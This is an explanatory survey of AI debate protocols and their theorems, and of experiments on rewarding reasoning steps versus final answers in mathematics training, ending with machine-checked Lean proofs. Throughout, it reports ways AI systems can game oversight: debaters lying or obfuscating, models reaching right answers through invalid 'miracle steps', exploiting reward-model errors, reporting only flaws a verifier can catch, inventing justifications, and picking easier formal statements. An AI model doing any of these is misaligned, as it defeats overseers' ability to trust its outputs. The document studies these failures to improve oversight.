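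Alice now picks an interval, and Bob's overall probability that its subclaim is true is 98/99. If she says this is too low, she gains 1/99 of the stake the 98 times out of 99 that the subclaim is true, and loses 98/99 of the stake the one time it is false. Her expected gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says "too high". Bob has kept her from profiting on average without locating the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the estimator needs only "reasonable uncertainty" about where a mistake might lie.

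### How stability limits Bob's lies

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob can lie about a true claim and spread the lie thinly over the subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how thin the lie can be. An AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical modelling assumption is justified. The agreed rule is that the claim is true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and 66 meet both conditions.

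To overturn the majority, Bob must make 17 of the 66 come out false, which leaves 49. If he chose the 17 at random each time, the verdict would always be wrong, but each of the 66 papers would come out false only about 26% of the time (17/66). If he did this in one debate out of ten, the verdict would be off by 10 percentage points and each paper by only 2.6. The ratio of these errors, 66/17 or about 3.9, is the largest that any lie can achieve here, and it is the ρ of this argument. In general, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probability for each subclaim can shift the probability of the main claim by at most ρε.

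The growing stakes make up for this dilution. Suppose the right answer is yes and Bob says 0, which deprives Alice of the opening reward of 1/256. To avoid contradicting himself, he must misjudge some subclaim by at least 1/4, some claim at the next level by at least 1/16, and some claim that the judge will rule on by at least 1/64. Alice follows the largest error down. At the bottom the stake is 1, so Bob loses at least 1/64, more than the 1/256 he gained. If he returns to honest estimates on the way, they contradict his earlier ones, and he loses at least as much at that point.

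The earlier definition of stability did not cover lies like the one about the 17 papers, because it included only estimates in which every conditional probability stays within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier draws were. Such errors very rarely occur together in large numbers. If each of the 66 papers comes out false at most 2.6% of the time, regardless of the rest, the chance that 17 or more are false in the same debate is less than one in a hundred billion, so the argument looks almost perfectly stable. Bob's lie has the same 2.6% error rate for each paper, but in each debate he makes either 17 papers false or none.

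The old definition also required ρ to be below 1, but no argument whose verdict depends on its subclaims can meet that requirement when errors can occur together. Bob can reverse all the values that matter in the same tenth of debates, which shifts the verdict's probability by at least as much as any subclaim's. The corrected definition measures Bob's overall probabilities, so it counts these lies, and ρ is at least 1 for any such argument.

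### What the two theorems bound

The first main result, Theorem 6.1, has a completeness half and a soundness half. Completeness assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and that the argument is ρ-stable. If each assumption fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on all but a fraction 2γ of them, however powerful Bob is.

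Soundness covers every strategy Alice might use, including obfuscation. For each one there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her payoff, averaged over questions, below

Pr[Alice's answer is right] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. The proof builds this Bob by repeated correction. It starts from estimates that treat all combinations of subclaim values as equally likely. Wherever a small test that consults Alice can tell draws from Bob's estimates apart from the true values, on average over questions, the proof adjusts the estimates. The tests run out after a limited number of adjustments, and each one adds only a small piece to Bob's program. Nobody could carry out this construction, because it uses the true values at every step. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him by other means.

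Bob's size is manageable only if each claim has few subclaims. The bound includes a factor of at least 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per claim, because Bob must represent a probability for every combination of values. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. The theorem therefore keeps q constant as the questions get longer.

Theorem 6.2 uses the payoffs to bound how often Alice answers wrongly after training. It assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then makes the best reply. If Alice answers wrongly on a fraction γ of questions, Bob can hold her payoff to about (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹. If each completeness condition fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, she could get at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest. She has no reason to accept less, so γ can't be much above 2ε. Allowing for η and for an equilibrium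 that is only approximate loosens the bound to γ < 5ε. If ε is 1%, Alice might still be wrong on almost 5% of questions.

Both theorems are about Alice's answer to the original question. Alice never says which subclaims are true, and Bob never says which are false. Estimates of 98/99 for each of 99 subclaims don't single out any of them as false, so the protocol gives no argument-level guarantee. Even the answer-level guarantee holds only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff in a single debate is only imperfectly correlated with whether the answer was correct.

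Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and larger models judged the claims at the bottom level. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, to imitate a leader and a follower. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that revealed nothing.

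Guan and Hou conclude that incentives at equilibrium don't reliably give gradient-based training something it can learn, and that small scale doesn't fully explain this. Their experiment only weakly supports the second conclusion. Even in a run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, which suggests the model was barely able to play the game. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' labels instead of giving it the protocol's payoffs, so the theorems don't directly apply to the game it learned.

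### Arguments that need every step

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, Barnes objected to the stability condition. As she read the original definition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This would rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

After the correction, her objection becomes that the protocol is impractical. If all 99 subclaims must hold, Bob can make one of them false at random. The verdict is then always wrong, though each subclaim is off by only 1/99, so ρ is 99. The protocol still works in principle, but with three levels an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/99⁴, or about one 96-millionth, which is too small a signal for any realistic training run to detect.

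Irving replied that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must also know the answers to its subclaims. Without the last condition, one could use algebra to produce any amount of independent "evidence" that nobody can evaluate.

The post describes stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety", because the soundness half of Theorem 6.1 doesn't assume it. If the truth has only fragile arguments, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward, as a dishonest one would. Developers would see her average payoff stay below the known threshold and could conclude that training had not worked. This protects them only if Bob has learned to play well, and they still lack a trustworthy answer in areas such as mathematics, where good arguments are usually fragile.

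Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose making fragile arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, ten software tests based on the same mistaken specification will all pass, and the vote will confirm the mistake.

Soundness also requires that Alice and Bob be similar models and that Bob have access to what Alice knows. Irving stated this condition when a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to steer through an argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

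### Sampling where errors would matter

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol removes several of these weaknesses. Alice now marks each subclaim she lists as true or false, and she loses at once if her markings don't produce her answer under the agreed rule. Bob then either wins by showing that the argument is more fragile than ρ allows, or picks one subclaim at random and continues the debate on that. The judge answers the last question directly, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

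Bob's sampling rule comes from a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of them together would change the verdict. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Among all such weightings he chooses the one with the smallest total:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over each sensitive block

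This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. After calculating ρ, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. In the example of the papers, a block must contain at least 17 of the 66 that Alice marked true, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17. The other 33 get no weight, since reversing them would only enlarge the majority.

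To prove that this works, suppose Alice's answer is false but her markings produce it. Correcting all her wrong markings would produce the right answer, which changes the verdict, so the wrong markings form a sensitive block. Their total weight is therefore at least 1 out of ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must now defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, she contradicts the judge with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, unless she has already lost. Throughout, Bob only has to understand which markings matter to the verdict, not which ones are wrong.

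| Subclaims marked true (of 99) | Rule | Errors needed to overturn the verdict | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking an error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Majority | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 66 | Majority | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | Majority | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | Majority | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 99 | All must hold | 1 | 99 | 1% |

With a limit of ρ = 4, the smallest majority Alice can claim without losing immediately is 66. Li and colleagues consider it natural to rule out narrower majorities, because people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. This reasoning makes sense for a survey of published papers, but not for a mathematical proof, which can be good even though one wrong step would make it fail.

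The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It applies to each question separately rather than on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. An honest Alice always wins if she can solve her subclaims and has a decomposition within the limit, and an honest Bob has at least his minimum chance of winning against any Alice. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has chosen. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable and tractable, though they report no training experiment.

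Bob also no longer needs to know what Alice knows, since his sampling rule uses only the agreed aggregation rule and her markings. The protocol still assumes that the aggregation rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaims have their true values, and that a person can easily check this. For example, if most published papers on a subject can be wrong, following the majority of them will not settle whether the modelling assumption is justified, however carefully Bob samples.

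### Three levels of 99 subclaims

Suppose that each claim in a debate has 99 subclaims, of which Alice marks 66 true, and that the debate has three levels with a limit of ρ = 4. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, the questions at the bottom. If Alice's main answer is false, each run of the debate catches her with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The chance that she is never caught in n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which drops below 1% after 293 runs. By then the judge has answered at most 293 questions, or 0.03% of the leaves.

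An honest Alice with a good enough argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the answer. When she loses at the bottom, the judge has also found a specific error, the false leaf. Bob finds it by luck, but if the answer is wrong, he is likely to find one over many runs.

The calculation changes if Alice's main answer is right but one of the 66 subclaims she marked true is false. Correcting that marking would still leave a majority of 65, so the marking isn't a sensitive block and the proof doesn't guarantee Bob a minimum chance of finding it. He picks it with probability 1/66. Alice then has to defend a false claim for two more levels, so he catches her with probability at least 1/16. His overall chance of exposing the false subclaim in one run is therefore at least 1/66 × 1/16, or 1 in 1,056. If Alice repeats the same argument, 293 runs would expose a false main answer with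 99% probability but guarantee only about a 24% chance of exposing the false subclaim. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would take 4,861 runs.

Errors lower down are harder to catch. If one leaf is false while every larger claim above it is true, Bob reaches it in a given run with probability 1/66³, or 1 in 287,496, so 293 runs have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If Alice's main answer is right but she wrongly marks a subclaim false, for example by dismissing a sound paper, Bob never finds the error, because he gives no weight to subclaims she marks false.

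Alice still has some incentive to get her subclaims right, because she could lose the debate over any error Bob might reach. But the theorem's guarantee about an error depends on whether the error changes the answer.

### The cost of asking whether every step is valid

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the entire tree of claims and may exchange any messages with Alice. The checker can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking for a human judgement on it. Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a second set of possible human judgements that reverses the main answer, while the checker's probability of accepting changes by at most

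m / ρᵈ

A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. If every vote in the example is split 66 to 33, ρᵈ is (66/17)³, or about 58.5, and 99% reliability takes at least 58 questions. The protocol uses up to 293, which is at most about five times the best possible number.

Together, these theorems have a consequence for argument-level guarantees, though this is an inference that Li and colleagues don't draw themselves. One could put the yes-or-no question "Is every step of this argument valid?" to the same protocol. But the aggregation rule for this question is "all must hold", whatever rule the original argument used. One invalid step makes the answer no, so ρ equals the number of subclaims, 99, and ρᵈ is 99³ = 970,299, which is the number of leaves.

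Suppose a checker must accept a fully valid argument at least 99% of the time, and one with a single invalid leaf at most 1% of the time. By the lower bound, it needs at least 0.98 × 970,299 human judgements, or 950,894. A checker that accepts the flawed argument half the time would still need 475,447. Checking only the answer, rather than every step, takes a few hundred questions for the same tree of claims.

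Rearranging the tree doesn't help. Alice could keep ρ at 4 by splitting each "all must hold" claim into four parts, but she would then need ten levels to cover 970,299 leaves, and 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576.

Backing each step with several pieces of evidence helps somewhat. Suppose the bottom level consists of votes, so that the tree has 99² = 9,801 steps, each decided by a majority of 99 pieces of evidence that all point the same way. It then takes 50 errors to make a step false. By the same proof, the minimum for 99% reliability falls to about 19,000 judgements, a fiftieth of the earlier number but still about two per step.

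Showing that fewer than 1% of the leaves are invalid takes far fewer checks than showing that every leaf is valid. If 459 randomly chosen leaves all pass, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% are invalid, though the argument could still contain 9,702 invalid leaves. Checking individual steps is therefore practical as long as some errors are acceptable.

The lower bound has three assumptions, and each suggests a possible way around it. One is that the leaves are distinct questions. If all 99 subclaims of an "all must hold" claim came down to the same question, one human judgement would settle them. Likewise, an argument that uses the same lemma a thousand times needs only one check of the lemma, plus a check that each use is legitimate.

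The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box whose workings the checker can't inspect. In the theory of interactive proofs, protocols become far more powerful when the verifier can use the internal structure of a computation. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this for human judgement, because it would mean reading the "code" behind a person's decisions. A verifier can do it for steps that a program can check, such as those of a formal proof, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

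The third assumption is that the checker has no private knowledge of where the flaw is. If Bob could see at once which branch was false, he would lead the judge straight to it, which is why Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognize this kind of understanding. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many parts of a debate transcript the judge must look at. It proves that when the answer depends on all n inputs, a randomized judge needs at least on the order of log n queries. For comparison, the base-2 logarithm of 970,299 is about 20. This count includes only the judge's queries, whereas the bound of Li and colleagues also includes any judgements Bob needs to find out where to send the judge.

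In doubly-efficient debate, Bob predicts the human answers himself, so people don't have to do his share of the work. The tree in the example would require about a million predictions, which may be feasible for an AI system. A tree with ten levels of 99 subclaims would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, far too many to check. But if the argument is stable with ρ = 4, securing the answer with the same ten levels would take only a few million runs.

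## Training experiments that reward steps or answers

Debate theorems describe what happens if training finds good strategies, while training experiments show what a reward produces in practice. Many of these experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer and people can check the steps. Outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it, while process supervision rewards each step according to whether it is valid.

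### Labels, predictions and scores

Developers can't hand-check every solution a model writes during training, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label each solution would get. They can then have the main model write many solutions to each problem and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the main model to make high-scoring solutions more likely.

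Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained outcome-supervised and process-supervised reward models to give a score after every step. For outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives every step the same label. If a three-step solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in step 2, and its final answer is right, all three steps are labelled "correct". The reward model learns to predict whether the solution will end in the right answer. For process supervision, a person marks the first major mistake, and the steps before it are labelled "correct" and the rest "incorrect". The labels for the same solution are then correct, incorrect, incorrect, and the reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. If the solution cancels the threes in 13/34 instead,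 the process labels stay the same, but all three outcome labels change to "incorrect" because the final answer is now wrong.

Developers have to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probabilities that the reward model gives to the steps. This is the validity test from *Right Is Not Enough*, with probabilities in place of 0s and 1s. A single step at 0.1 keeps the whole solution at or below 0.1, and long solutions score lower because each slightly uncertain step reduces the product.

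Rewards for individual steps can still depend entirely on answers. Human step labels are expensive, and some methods generate labels automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. After someone has cancelled the sixes and written 1/4, almost every continuation will end in 1/4, so the invalid step would get a label close to 1. Another method, PRIME, also derives its step rewards from answer labels. For AI agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers must use an action's eventual outcome to estimate whether the action was correct.

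### Grade-school word problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, grade-school math word problems whose answers are whole numbers. All their models started from the same language model. Some learned from answers alone, over several rounds. In each round, the model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with the right final answer, and the model trained on them. Others imitated full solutions written by people.

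The researchers measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step. Such solutions meet an answer-level guarantee but not an argument-level one. To estimate trace error, people checked the steps of 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
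|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two models got almost the same number of answers right. But out of 1,000 problems, the first would give about 151 right answers with flawed solutions, and the second about 89. The exact gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed. If a step counted as wrong only when both raters marked it wrong, the trace error rates were 7.9% for the first model and 4.8% for the second. If one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

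One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's solution was flawed but reached the right answer. It worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

The outcome reward model was trained on answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. This would explain why a model trained on the reward model's scores had a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for one trained directly on answers. They warn against expecting the same result in other domains. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads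 to a wrong answer, but manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

That example is also one of the paper's safety arguments for process supervision. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could get more reward by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action, a later change in the user's preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The experiment on word problems could not test this argument.

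### Step labels for harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first incorrect one. A reward model, a version of GPT-4 trained on these labels, then ranked many solutions to each of 500 test problems. The top-ranked solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems.

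The process reward model picked correct answers more often than an outcome reward model or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the vote. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for each method. Step labels from the large process reward model worked best, a single label per solution from that model came second, and labels from checking the final answer came last. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, which a check of the final answer labels as correct.

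All these figures come from a program that graded the selected solutions by their final answer, and the main results don't include how many had valid steps. The training data also contains relatively little information about flawed solutions with right answers, because people were mostly shown solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, which made each label more informative. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show whether that model would have learned to write valid steps or steps that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

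Some recent work on step rewards still reports success as accuracy. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards checkable steps in logic problems because a correct answer may come with invalid reasoning. It reports average gains of 6.39% and 5.00% on six benchmarks for two model families. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), step rewards raised a model's accuracy on held-out problems to about 47%, compared with 43% and 42% for two other methods. That paper's prompt for checking steps gives the checking model the correct answer and tells it to assume all previous steps are right.

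### What rewarding only answers does to reasoning

By 2025, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check had become a standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer, but training rewards only the answer. Whether this also improves the reasoning depends on how often invalid reasoning leads to right answers.

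Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a condition under which it does. They study a common method in which the model attempts the same problem many times and each attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. Attempts with a positive result become more likely. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning. If valid reasoning gives the right answer with probability α and invalid reasoning with probability β, the average results for a large group are

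valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

As long as α is greater than β, training favours valid reasoning on average. For example, if half the attempts are valid, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average is about +0.61 for valid attempts and −0.61 for invalid ones.

Training can still reward a particular invalid argument. In the same example, every attempt with a right answer gets +0.82, so an attempt that cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the same reward as one that divides both numbers by 16. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model tends to use invalid reasoning that happens to give right answers, and that training may then strengthen this tendency.

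They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. A problem counted as solved only if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and valid reasoning. A smaller model judged the reasoning, checking each attempt several times. On two years of the AIME, an American high-school math contest, the trained model stayed clearly ahead however many attempts they allowed. When only the answers counted, the original model caught up, because with enough attempts it reached many right answers by flawed reasoning. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas its training had used math problems with whole-number answers.

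Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 rounds, a substantial fraction of the solutions were still flawed, even though the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. This may be because, under the formula, attempts at a question all earn the average reward if they all give the right answer, so training no longer favours those with valid reasoning.

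In some tasks, a model's reasoning may have little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model separately on 40 kinds of puzzles. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut it off at successive points and measured how much the model's probability for the answer changed. By this measure, the reasoning became less important on 19 tasks, and on 18 it had almost no effect by the end of training. They also asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without seeing the question. On 17 tasks the two results agreed less often after training, which suggests that the reasoning had become vaguer.

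Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. In one matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a rough plan with no intermediate results. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, but a reader needs written steps to check their validity. Yu and colleagues added a reward for each measure, which restored both without reducing accuracy. A little training on good worked examples beforehand also helped.

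### Right answers that appear from nowhere

How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning depends heavily on the problems and the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the correctness of the answer and of the reasoning almost always matched. It suggests that so many answers are possible that invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right one. By contrast, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a benchmark that found invalid reasoning in up to 51.8% of right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, though these solutions came from older models.

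A model can also reach the right answer without deriving it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people examine solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They sorted the flaws into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, such as their example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is the miracle step, where the right result suddenly appears after confused or irrelevant work.

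Mang and colleagues then asked the model for answers without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model probably remembers some answers from its original training data, although the evidence is only correlational. If so, the argument that there are too many possible answers to guess correctly doesn't apply, because the model isn't guessing.

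To discourage such solutions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem. The schemes require, for example, that each step be explicitly linked to the one before. They trained a small reward model to score each solution from 0 to 10 using these schemes, then used it in place of the answer check. The main comparison allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and valid reasoning. The share solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

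| Flaw in right-answer solutions | After training on answers | After training on marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking their conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the final answer | 67 | 118 |

Errors that don't affect the final answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. Such errors matter to an argument-level guarantee but not to an answer-level one. Even after the new training, the share of AIME problems solved was 21.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning had to be valid than when only the answer counted. Gemini, which had written the marking schemes, also graded the solutions for validity in these tests. The researchers compared its grades with human experts' grades and found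 high agreement and no bias towards their own method.

### Grading proofs by their faults

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. The training of DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore starts from experts' grades. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample from 0 to 1. The system then learned in three stages:

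1. The grader, called the verifier, learns to match the experts' grades and to name only real faults. The second model that checks those faults, the meta-verifier, learns from experts' ratings of the verifier's reports.
2. A generator learns to write proofs and assess them, with the verifier's grade as most of its reward.
3. The verifier and meta-verifier label new, harder proofs, which become training data for the next round.

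Because of the meta-verifier, a report that rightly gives the cancelled sixes a 0 but blames the next step can lose its whole reward.

Stage 2 also rewards the generator for assessing its own proof accurately. Shao and colleagues had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to label it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore give the proof's grade a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A proof that deserves a grade of 0 earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator grades it 0 and identifies the faults correctly, and no reward if the generator gives it full marks. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

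But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives it a score of 1, the generator earns the full reward by claiming that the proof is perfect, but only 0.76 by reporting the flaw and giving itself a 0. The formula therefore rewards the generator for reporting only the errors that the verifier can find.

Stage 3 has a similar limit, because repeated checking helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. The system writes many independent reports on each new proof and has the meta-verifier check any faults listed in them. If enough reports with the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade. If the reports reveal no genuine fault in the proof, it gets a 1. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if each report has only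 a 1% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent reports all miss it about 53% of the time, compared with less than 4% if the chance is 5%. If the verifier never recognizes that kind of flaw, the reports always miss it.

In results reviewed by human experts, the system used a large amount of computing to completely solve 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for those 20 problems passed all 64 checks. For the others, the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier can judge contest proofs by such a generator, but the sample is too small to bound how often the verifier misses an error.

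The meta-verifier also writes a report listing what is wrong with the verifier's analysis, and then gives a rating. At this top level, Shao and colleagues supervise only the rating, which is rewarded for matching an expert's. The meta-verifier could therefore earn full reward for a correct rating with invented reasons. A third checker could grade those reasons, but its own reasons could also be invented.

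Outside mathematics, graders' reasons can get worse if training rewards only their choices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares two ways of training models to choose the better of two responses. Models rewarded only for the right choice agreed with people more often, but their reasons drifted away from people's. The models relied more on style and made more claims that were too vague to check. The drift reversed when models were also rewarded for reasons that matched people's. The two methods scored almost equally well on the choices, so measuring only the choices would not have revealed the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* likewise found that models often made the right choice but gave a flawed critique.

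### Why a high score is only evidence

A learned reward model predicts the label a step or answer would get, and both the labels and the predictions can be wrong. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that if people make systematic mistakes when labelling outputs, the reward model can learn to approve subtly incorrect or manipulative ones. Reward models may also fail on problems unlike those they trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models of the time typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

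Mang and colleagues measured how well three checkers detected flawed solutions that had right answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a checker catches with the share of its flags that are justified, and is 1 for a perfect checker. Their own reward model scored 0.693, and one of the others, an existing process reward model, scored about 0.38. 98.2% of the solutions their reward model gave 0 were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it gave the full score of 10.

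Searching for the highest score makes the reward model's mistakes more likely to affect which solution is chosen. Suppose a reward model gives a top score to only 1 in 1,000 invalid solutions, and a model can't solve a problem validly. If the model writes 1,860 solutions, the number Lightman and colleagues generated per problem, the chance that at least one invalid solution gets a top score is about 84%. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by making whatever scored highly more common. The error rate on the new solutions may then be far higher than the rate developers measured on earlier ones. A test on a fixed sample therefore can't give an argument-level guarantee for the trained model's solutions, let alone a soundness guarantee.

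*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also distinguishes a learned reward model, which predicts whether a step is right, from a program that checks it. It derives its proposed checks from declarations of each operation's input and output types. These checks can't be gamed on the points they cover, but they may cover little. For example, a check that a step takes a fraction and returns a fraction would accept the cancelled sixes.

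### Machine-checked proofs

The most complete check of this kind is a formal proof. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every inference. If a proof passes, every step is valid, barring bugs in the checker or extra assumptions that someone has added. The bound η on accepted arguments with unflagged errors is therefore close to zero, regardless of how the author found the proof or whether they wanted to deceive anyone. When a proof fails, Lean shows where the check failed.

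The drawback is that an author must spell out details that a human reader would accept without explanation, since the checker rejects any step with a gap in its justification. AI systems have become much better at this. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a specialized system from Google DeepMind, needed intensive computation to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language.

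Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean treats 13 and 34 as natural numbers by default, and natural-number division rounds down. Both 13/34 and 1/4 therefore equal 0, and Lean accepts a valid proof that 13/34 = 1/4. To state the claim about fractions, which is false, the author has to specify that the numbers are rational.

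The formal statement is therefore an unchecked premise, and almost all of the remaining risk is that it doesn't match the intended claim. This is still a great improvement, because a reader has to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. But an AI system that writes the formal statements and is rewarded for proofs that pass can gain by choosing a statement that is easier to prove than the intended claim. Developers can prevent this by setting the statement beforehand, as they can with contest problems, but for new research somebody first has to translate the claim into a formal statement.

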